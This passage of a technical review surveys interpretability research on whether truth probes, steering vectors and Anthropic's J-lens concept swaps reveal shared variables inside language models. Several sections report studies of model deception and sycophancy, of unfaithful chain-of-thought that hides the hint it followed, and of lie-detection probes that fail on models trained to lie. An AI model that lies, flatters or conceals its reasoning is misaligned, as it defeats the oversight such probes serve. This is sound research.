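Newer work on multiple-choice questions fits the mixed case better. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compute a direction from about fifty questions by subtracting the average activation for each question's wrong answers from the activation for its right answer, then averaging the differences. To answer a new question, they pick the option whose activation lies furthest along the direction. They compared directions from ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU biology (school-level exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

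The ARC direction nevertheless helped on several other tests. The table gives its effect in percentage points, compared with picking the option the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
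| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The gains on TruthfulQA are small compared with those from TruthfulQA's own direction, and they start from a low baseline because the models' own probabilities give low accuracy there. Transfer appears to fail on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The method may not suit that test, though, since a direction computed from HellaSwag itself also lowered accuracy in Gemma and Llama.

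On biology the ARC direction beat the one computed from biology questions, which gained nothing in Qwen and 7.7 points in Gemma. Armstrong and colleagues put this down to MMLU's small calibration sets, which have only 10 to 30 examples per subject. If they are right, the same noise would also have lowered the cosines. Suppose two researchers estimate the same direction, of length 1, and each estimate carries independent random noise of length n. In a space with thousands of dimensions the two noise vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to the direction, so the cosine between the estimates is about

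1 / (1 + n²)

With n = 2 this is 0.2, even though there is only one direction. A useful control is to split one task's examples in half, compute a direction from each half, and see how high a cosine two estimates of the same direction can reach.

A direction can also fail when the answer format changes. When models wrote free-form answers to TriviaQA questions, using the ARC direction to choose among five candidates gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% without it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) similarly found, in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

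### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared variable

A probe learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data, including cues that exist only there. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that failed transfer should not be treated as evidence that no general direction exists, since training may have missed it. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asked for false statements, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe for literal truth should fail on labels like these, so its failure is little evidence about whether the network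 has a truth variable.

Ying and colleagues also question the plain cosine. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in most others, and a probe's weights in the quiet directions have almost no effect on its scores. They weight each direction by its variance instead:

cos(A, B) = w(A)ᵀΣw(B) / √( w(A)ᵀΣw(A) · w(B)ᵀΣw(B) )

where w(A) and w(B) are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The plain cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposed. The weighted cosine is 0.83. Across pairs of datasets the weighted version accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, and the plain one for 56%.

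The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another that ranks the items in the same way will also do well. Still, the figure shows that a low plain cosine establishes little, and both Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues relied on plain cosines in their geometric analyses.

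Training a probe on several tasks at once often restores performance. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on a single question set had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 when tested on others. Joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with a billion parameters or more. Ying and colleagues found that a jointly trained probe did about as well on every domain as the best individually trained probes.

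A probe that works on every task it was trained on is weaker evidence for a shared variable than it appears. Suppose a network records the correctness of its answers about capitals in one number and the correctness of its sums in another, and each number stays at zero during the other task. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads correctness perfectly on both tasks, although the network has two task-specific variables. Azizian and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they added up seven separately trained probes. The sum worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks, and both came close to the task-specific probes. Only testing on a task left out of training can distinguish a common direction from a sum of task-specific ones, and their probes did badly on held-out tasks. Ying and colleagues cite more encouraging work in which probes trained on over 40 datasets generalised robustly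 across tasks, so six training tasks may have been too few.

Ying and colleagues tested this more directly by erasing the part of the activations that predicted one kind of truth, then retraining probes on the rest. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. They conclude that general, partly shared and domain-specific directions coexist. Training can also change how well probes transfer. Probes for factual truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

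Harder tasks raise a separate difficulty. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five, where a probe trained on those lists scored 0.82. The second figure matters because it shows that the information was there to read. Without it, a low score could mean only that the new activations contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measures a probe's score R² between a floor, which simple features of the input can already reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

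share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a shift in the data cut a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling on R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of it that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. From the raw scores alone, the representation would have seemed to get worse.

### Why successful transfer does not establish use

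A probe can also transfer because both tasks contain the same confound. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that deceive rivals but not allies. In trials with allies, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either one. The probe would transfer very well to more trials with allies, but that would not show which of the two it detects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a related gap in lie detection. Across 31 open models, probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but they did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training.

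Some properties seem to have a common direction. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that probes for machine-written text transfer well, and that their weights are highly similar within benchmarks and moderately similar across them. But a language model might have such a direction because machine-written text has a consistent style, even if no later component uses the direction.

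Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing the tips, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he does not use them when he invests. To test whether a model uses the truth directions they had found with probes, Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along them. The general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the domain-specific ones improved it.

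## Steering vectors carried across tasks and formats

Researchers judge a steering vector by its effect on behaviour, so steering avoids a weakness of probes, which can find directions that no later layer uses. Researchers can also make a vector from one kind of prompt and add it while the model processes another kind. For example, they can test whether a vector made from multiple-choice questions about antonyms also makes the model produce antonyms when the question is open-ended. If it does, the model may use the same internal variable for both kinds of prompt.

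### Vectors from contrasting prompts

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses a common method on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, the researcher runs Llama 2-7B-Chat once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer, and records the activations at the answer token. The steering vector v is the average difference between the paired activations.

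These vectors work well for some behaviours and poorly for others, and on some prompts they have the opposite of the intended effect. Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and v, helps to predict which vectors will work. Across the 36 sets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer prompts where the effect was reversed. If the differences all have the same length and an average cosine of c with one another, their agreement with v is about √c when there are many pairs. An agreement of 0.5 therefore requires an average cosine of only 0.25 between differences. Even when agreement is high, the differences may have nothing more in common than a shift from "No" to "Yes".

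Steering vectors can also work when the related activations don't align with them consistently. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the headings that models write before a reasoning step or a call to a tool such as a search engine. Adding the vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls per maths problem from 1.93 to 0.35, and removing that direction from the activations raised it to 2.25. But the activations at tool calls varied widely in how they aligned with the vector, and different tools relied on largely different features.

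### Vectors from selected attention heads

Function vectors start from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, illustrate the method with English-to-Spanish translation. A correct prompt gives ten examples, such as dog → perro and cat → gato, and then a new English word. A shuffled prompt contains the same words wrongly paired, as in dog → gato and cat → perro. The researcher runs the model on the shuffled prompt, replaces one attention head's output with that head's average output on correct prompts, and measures how much the probability of the right answer y rises:

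effect of head = P(y | shuffled, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled)

The function vector combines the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. A few heads can be enough. Shih and colleagues used three in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Llama-3.1-8B.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether such vectors represent a relation like "antonym" in the same way across prompt formats. They tested seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural) in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French) and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

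They ranked the attention heads in two ways. For function vectors, they used the effect defined above, averaged over all the formats. For what they call concept vectors, they used a similarity score that doesn't depend on the model's answer. They computed the cosine between a head's outputs on every pair of prompts, then the rank correlation between these cosines and a table that has 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others. A head scores high if its outputs are similar for a French antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt, but different for antonyms and plurals.

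The two rankings selected different heads from similar layers. In all four models, they had no heads in common in their top five and at most four in their top twenty. In Llama 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while those from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although some grouping by type of question remained, with an average cosine of 0.55. Opiełka and colleagues selected the concept heads for being insensitive to format, which accounts for some of this contrast, so steering is the fairer test.

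For that test, the researchers wrote prompts containing three examples of one relation, two examples of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. Models tend to translate the new word, and a successful vector makes them apply the other relation instead. Given "salty", Llama 70B put a probability of 49% on the start of the French translation and 2% on "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector from each format, with the increase in percentage points.

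| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts carried the language as well as the relation, while the one from multiple-choice prompts carried mainly the bracket that opens an answer. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, so part of what they carry seems to be a general signal for a foreign language. Across the experiment, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on which prompts they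 came from.

The selection rules can explain much of this trade-off. A head ranks high for function vectors if it raises the probability of the exact next token, and the correct token depends on both the relation and the format. A head that carries "antonym, answered in French" is therefore more useful on French prompts than one that carries only "antonym". The similarity ranking places the same head lower because it includes the language.

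Patching within one format might have favoured heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also recorded head outputs in one format and inserted them into another. This test again identified some of the function vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. Inserting outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by up to 0.23, even though the two formats' function vectors are nearly at right angles. The same heads evidently matter in several formats but produce different outputs in each.

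Concept vectors are also limited, as they had almost no effect on prompts without examples and only worked when the prompt already contained the relation. A concept vector therefore seems to strengthen a relation rather than introduce it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect a relation that function vector heads then carry out, or may belong to a separate backup pathway.

### Transfer between vectors that point in different directions

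Rewording a question matters less than changing its format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight wordings for each of twelve tasks and tested vectors from one wording on the others in six models. Nadaf also calls these function vectors, but built them from whole activations, by subtracting the average on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors gave 74% accuracy both on their own wording and on others. When vectors were used on other wordings, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% for past tenses and from 83% to 66% for Spanish translation, and rose slightly for plurals.

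This is a fairly easy test of transfer because every prompt names the task, as in "The opposite of hot is" or "antonym(hot) =". The vector might only be signaling the model to answer briefly, as the examples do, without specifying the task. Adding the plural vector to antonym prompts would show how much of the effect depends on matching the vector to the task.

Nadaf found that the cosine between two wordings' vectors barely predicted transfer. Once the task was known, it explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly reports that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

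Vectors for faithful reasoning show the same pattern across datasets. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it discloses what the answer depended on. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested such vectors in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Each vector was the average activation in reasoning that mentioned the hint minus the average in reasoning that left it out. Steering reliably increased mentions only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. In that model, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

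Vectors from one dataset worked about as well on another as that dataset's own vectors did. Across the three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it came from. The 0.97 figure is too high because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When Nguyen and colleagues measured them on separate halves, the correlation was 0.75.

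Some of these vectors hardly aligned. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector had a cosine of 0.15 with the GPQA vector and 0.04 with the MMLU vector, yet it worked on MMLU. This may be partly because the BBH vector came from layer 3, while the GPQA and MMLU vectors came from layers 15 and 10, and the layers in between can turn one direction into another. But a difference in layers cannot explain every case. Nguyen and colleagues also found vectors by optimisation, adjusting them until the model was likely to write a sentence acknowledging the hint. These were almost exactly at right angles to the vectors from average differences at the same layer, but had similar effects.

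Perpendicular vectors can still change the same variable. Suppose later layers read a single direction w = (1, 0). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but each changes the reading by 1. In general, m unit vectors can be mutually perpendicular and each have a component of 1/√m along w. With four vectors that component is 0.5, and the rest of each vector may have no effect. The nearly perpendicular function vectors could likewise share a component, as long as it is small.

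The pattern in Nguyen and colleagues' results also fits the formula for several uses of one scalar variable, E(j,k) = a(j)b(k), with nearly the same a for every vector. But a general tendency to comment on more of the prompt could also explain the pattern. The evidence that steering made the model's reasoning more faithful is mixed. On MMLU, steering barely changed how often the model chose the hinted option, while the share of those choices made without mentioning the hint fell from 31% to 5%, as expected if its reasoning became more faithful. On GPQA, that share fell only from 39% to 37%, although mentions of the hint rose by about 6 points. Most of the added mentions were in answers that had not followed the hint, so the vector may have increased talk about hints more than it increased faithfulness.

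### Equal-norm controls

If vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect, direction might not matter at all. Shih and colleagues tested this in two settings, chosen because function vectors worked well in them: turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. They added each vector to shuffled prompts and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right answer. A score of 1 means the vector moved it as far as patching in the correct prompt's activations at the final token in every remaining layer. The table compares vectors of equal length.

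| Vector added | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Correct-minus-shuffled difference for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the function vector for the task worked, but in Qwen three other vectors did at least as well, including one made for a different task. If a vector made for another task helps Qwen find past tenses, the effect is poor evidence that the original vector contains "past tense". Any of the structured vectors might help by, for instance, weakening the influence of the wrongly paired examples. The Llama and Qwen tests also differ in task, layer and strength, so the results do not show that steering is generally more specific in Llama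 than in Qwen.

The function vectors were also much longer than the changes the models produce themselves. At the steered layer, the difference between activations for correct and shuffled prompts had a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, and the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long. When scaled down to those median lengths, the vectors had effects of only 0.007 and 0.017. Patching in the correct prompt's activation at that one layer and position had similarly small effects.

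Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model reaches on a correct prompt. But the weak effects at natural length don't require a different mechanism. Dividing Qwen's 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, so its response was roughly proportional to the vector's length. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, which is within the measured uncertainty range. Still, the results suggest that the natural change at that one position and layer contributes very little to the answer.

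The vectors that worked for direct answers also failed when Shih and colleagues changed the answer format. The task stayed the same, but the model had to answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and the prompt set which label stood for the right answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of the test pairs and Llama on 70%. A vector that helped the model find the right answer should favour whichever label the prompt gave to that answer. But the part of the steering effect that followed the assignment was negative in both models, and another part favoured the same label regardless of what it stood for.

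The same researchers also compared steering with an edit to a variable they had identified. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. An edit confined to 16 dimensions flipped one bit of the current state. In one version of the task, the model then applied the next move to the flipped bit on 80% of items, and its answer changed accordingly when the next move was different. A function vector made for the same flip succeeded on 64% of items, but only 6–13% of its squared length was inside those 16 dimensions.

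Shih and colleagues infer that the vector doesn't simply write to the variable, but the vector could still work partly through the variable. The vector was 2.19 times as long as the edit and had a median cosine of 0.254 with it, so it moved the state about 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times as far along the edit's direction as the edit did. Removing the component along that direction from the vector and repeating the test would show whether the rest has any effect.

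### Testing for a direct output push

Some steering vectors seem to work by making particular words more likely. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which applies a model's output head to an intermediate state as if it were the final one, to check at each layer whether the right answer gets the highest score. Billa then built a vector for one answer by subtracting the average activation on prompts with other answers from the average on prompts with that answer, and added it to the activations on the other prompts. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the best lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

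Billa's explanation amounts to a direct output push, which is possible because the output head, C, is roughly linear:

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

In Gemma-2-2B, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 of 26 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 had no effect. Trained probes separated the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

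The correlation partly reflects concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. One exception supports the explanation. The lens could read whether a number was odd or even with 27% accuracy, but steering towards "odd" failed, and the word ranked only 13,440th in C(v), the head's scores for the vector itself.

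Billa's tests favor steering vectors that push the output directly, because they count the same word as success on every prompt. One set mixed questions about capitals, continents and languages, and counted a higher probability of "Spanish" as success on all of them, even after "Japan is located in". An edit that replaced Japan with Spain should have produced "Europe" after that prompt.

In Nadaf's tests, where the right answer changes with the input, the vectors behave differently. When Nadaf applied the output head to the vectors, correct answers made up only about 0.3–3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens on average. That was also true of vectors with over 90% accuracy, such as those for past tenses and plurals. These vectors could not have worked by raising the scores of all the possible answers and leaving the model to pick the right one.

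Nadaf also reports vectors that steer a model even though the lens cannot decode the answer at any layer. This happened in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, while the reverse happened in 3. In the base Llama model, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy on capitals, but the lens never exceeded 5.6% on the unsteered model, even when an answer anywhere in its top ten tokens counted as correct. In 5 of the 10 cases, a small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer, so the information was present in a form that the output head cannot decode.

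Different scoring may account for some of the remaining gap. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but counted the lens as correct only if it gave the answer as the next token. At the last layer, the lens's output is essentially the model's own next-token prediction, yet its accuracy on capitals stayed below 8% at every layer, even after steering. The steered model must often have named the capital a token or more later, or written it with a different token from the one used to score the lens. The finding that the vectors don't contain the answers is more secure. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering on object colours raised the lens's accuracy from 1% to 92%, so in that case the later layers evidently produced the answer after receiving the vector.

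The scoring in Shih and colleagues' comparison also makes it unlikely that the vectors work by directly pushing the model's output toward certain words. They measured the right answer against another answer from the same task, such as one Spanish word against another, so a vector that made all Spanish words more likely, or the same few words every time, would gain little on average. When they added the vectors after the last layer, the effects were close to zero (−0.03 and 0.06), but they don't rely on that experiment because its numerical precision did not meet a limit they had set in advance.

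### From transfer to a shared variable

Even a vector that acts through later layers may change more than its intended concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences whose voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area were known. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nearly every feature tracked a single property, and each property was spread over at least ten features. By the usual measures of separation, steering one feature should therefore have changed only one property.

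Steering a feature generally changed several properties, even when those properties had been uncorrelated in the autoencoder's training sentences, and although the features acted on separate subspaces. These two findings are compatible because later components can combine what earlier layers represent separately. Suppose tense and sentiment are the two coordinates of a state, and a later component computes their sum. Steering either coordinate changes the sum and everything that depends on it. Two uses can thus respond to the same edit because their inputs mix downstream, even if they don't both depend on the edited concept. Even when features have separate directions, it is still necessary to check that steering leaves unchanged the behaviours that should stay the same.

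Most transfer experiments vary the source of the steering vector more than the downstream uses they test. Opiełka and colleagues took antonym vectors from three formats but measured nearly all of their effects on open-ended answers. This tests whether the formats encode the relation in the same way (Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity) more than whether several downstream uses depend on the same variable. Successful transfer shows that the model responds to the vector in the new setting, but not that it uses that direction without steering or that the response depends on the same components in both settings.

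Opiełka and colleagues found the best evidence here for something more abstract when they wrote the mixed prompts in Spanish. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model favour Spanish antonyms, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). The vectors could hardly have carried Spanish answers, so the model must have combined the relation with the language of the new prompt. A shared antonym variable should also work for multiple-choice questions, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Inserting any head's output from an open-ended prompt into a multiple-choice one raised the probability of the right answer by at most 0.02.

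## One concept swapped under many different questions

Keeping the edit fixed and varying the question is a more direct test for a shared variable than moving steering vectors between prompts. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using swaps such as France for China.

### A vector for every word

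The edit requires a direction for each concept. Gurnee and colleagues obtained these directions with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the words the model produces, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in number i of the final layer's state per unit change in number j of the state at the chosen layer. The researchers computed this table for each position t in a passage and each position t′ from t onward, then averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

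J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(chosen layer, t)

For a single passage, the table reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how that particular passage uses the concept. Averaging over many passages leaves mostly the general tendency.

The output head has a vector u for each word in the vocabulary, and the word's score is the inner product of u with the final state. Combining u with J gives the word's J-lens vector at the chosen layer:

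v = Jᵀu

Adding a little of v to the state raises the word's score in an average context. Researchers can also read a state by ranking every word on how far the state lies along that word's vector.

Suppose the final state has two numbers and the first is the score for "China", so u = (1, 0). If the later layers swap the two numbers, a state of (0, 1) at the chosen layer becomes (1, 0) at the end, so v = (0, 1). The logit lens applies the output head without correcting for this swap, so it would use (1, 0) as the direction for China and fail to detect it.

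For a source concept s and a target concept t, present in amounts c(s) and c(t), a swap of strength α works out as

h ← h + α(c(s) − c(t))(v(t) − v(s))

At normal strength (α = 1), the swap exchanges the two amounts. At double strength, the toy network's readings of 2 for France and 1 for China become 0 and 3. Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at every token position and across a band of middle layers.

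This design is particularly good at testing the rival explanation that the edit directly pushes the model to say a certain word. The J-lens vector for "China" is by construction a direction that makes the model say "China", so a direct push would make the model name China as the capital of France. If the model says "Beijing" instead, it probably computed the capital after the edit. The vectors also come from ordinary text rather than prompts about capitals or continents, so they are less likely to contain the answer already, though the vector for "China" could still overlap with the one for "Beijing".

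### Sixteen functions and 192 trials

The test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four functions, which are prompts completed by different facts about a concept, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". Four concepts make 12 ordered pairs of source and target, so there were 48 swaps across the four categories. Each swap was tried on its category's four functions, for 192 trials. A trial succeeded if the target's answer became the model's most likely next token.

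In Claude Sonnet 4.5, 76 trials succeeded at normal strength (40%) and 101 at double strength (53%). Few of these successes can be accidents, because a trial succeeded only if one particular answer overtook the correct answer for the country, month, animal or number that the prompt named.

The evidence for a shared variable depends mostly on how often one swap changed several answers, which can't be determined from the total number of successes. Seventy-six successes could come from 19 swaps that each changed all four answers, or from 48 swaps that each changed one or two. But since a swap can succeed at most four times, at least 10 of the 48 swaps must have produced the right new answer to two or more questions. At double strength, the minimum is 18.

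### Weakly present concepts and number words

Swaps failed mostly when the source concept was only weakly present before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues measured presence by the cosine similarity between the unedited state and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

The swap formula explains part of this pattern. The size of the edit is proportional to c(s) − c(t), so if France has a reading of 0.2 and China 0.1, a swap moves the state only a tenth as far as it does when the readings are 2 and 1. If China has the higher reading, the swap moves the state towards France. In either case, a failure is weak evidence that the uses rely on separate copies, because the edit did little or nothing to move the state towards China. The additional successes at double strength fit this explanation.

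Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the failures with number words. The model may compute with small integers in a part of its state that the J-lens does not cover, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the vectors for the corresponding words. Neither explanation can hold for all numbers, because swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the length Claude reported for a line of text.

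Mismatched vectors do cause some failures elsewhere. The J-lens has one vector per token, and "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens. Swapping the vector for its first fragment, "tch", did not change the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake*. Gurnee and colleagues then built vectors for the whole names "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" from the model's activations just before it would write each one. Swapping these changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The concept could be edited all along, but not with the single-token vector. A similar experiment with number words could help decide between the two readings.

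### Swapping a step the model never writes down

In the function test, the prompt names the source concept, but in a second experiment the model has to infer it. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

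Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 similar two-step questions, each time choosing the new intermediate concept at random from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might contain some of the vector for "6", in which case swapping the animal would insert the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers, 8 for 6, and compared the two edits at different depths. If the animal swap worked only because it contained the numbers, both edits should take effect in the same layers. The animal swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, but it is good evidence that in those trials the model used the animal before working out the number.

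Some cases are even harder to explain by supposing that the swap carries the answer itself. One prompt showed the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The J-lens showed words for repeating after a happy outcome and for switching after a sad one. Exchanging these strategies changed the choice from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad case. The general meaning of "switch" doesn't favour the letter B, so the model must have combined the strategy with the history in the prompt. A history that ends in B would be a useful further control, because the same swap should then produce the opposite letter.

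Another prompt was a request in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the model's representations of the English words "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long". This kind of swap also works on plans. Before a model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its J-lens readout included "fight", and it ended the line with "the coming fight". With "fight" swapped for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the plan influenced the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

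A state contains much more about a concept than its J-lens vector. To find out how much the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues made a second kind of vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it. They split this vector into a part that a combination of 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping single J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original values.

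The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder mostly acts by changing the J-lens part in later layers. The drop is also evidence against one form of the multi-variable explanation, in which many separate copies of the concept are spread across the state and each drives a different answer. If most of those copies lay outside the J-lens part, swapping the remainder should have worked better.

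### How widely the weights connect to these vectors

If many components use the J-lens vectors, the network's weights should produce a stronger response to them than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1, passed it through the next layer's MLP, and compared the size of the output with the size of the output for random directions. The ratio was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again towards the end. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout. A separate analysis of connections to single neurons found that directions close to the J-lens vectors connect to neurons more strongly and more broadly than other directions.

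The researchers then looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another without mixing them up, and selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. As a control, they randomly rotated all the vectors together, which preserves the angles between them, and found no heads that stood out as much for the rotated vectors. Disabling the selected heads removed a third of the 25 highest-ranked words from the J-lens readout at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for randomly chosen heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

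The MLPs respond strongly to the vectors partly because of how the researchers built them. Multiplying u by Jᵀ favours the directions to which later layers respond most, so a random direction is a weak baseline. The measurement also captures only the total size of a response, so an MLP could respond strongly to the vector for France and do only one thing with it. The weights therefore make wide use of the vectors plausible, but the swaps are needed to show that a particular answer depends on them.

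### When swapping the answer works better

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the study. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the study's central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared working memory, and considers the swaps of unspoken concepts among the best evidence for it. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried to reproduce the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed success.

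Swapping concepts between languages worked. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda's team could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic at all. In the Anthropic study, the J-lens had shown the result of each step in a calculation such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, first 21, then 42, then 49. Nanda thinks the failures on Qwen may come from mistakes in the replication or from the model's weaker abilities.

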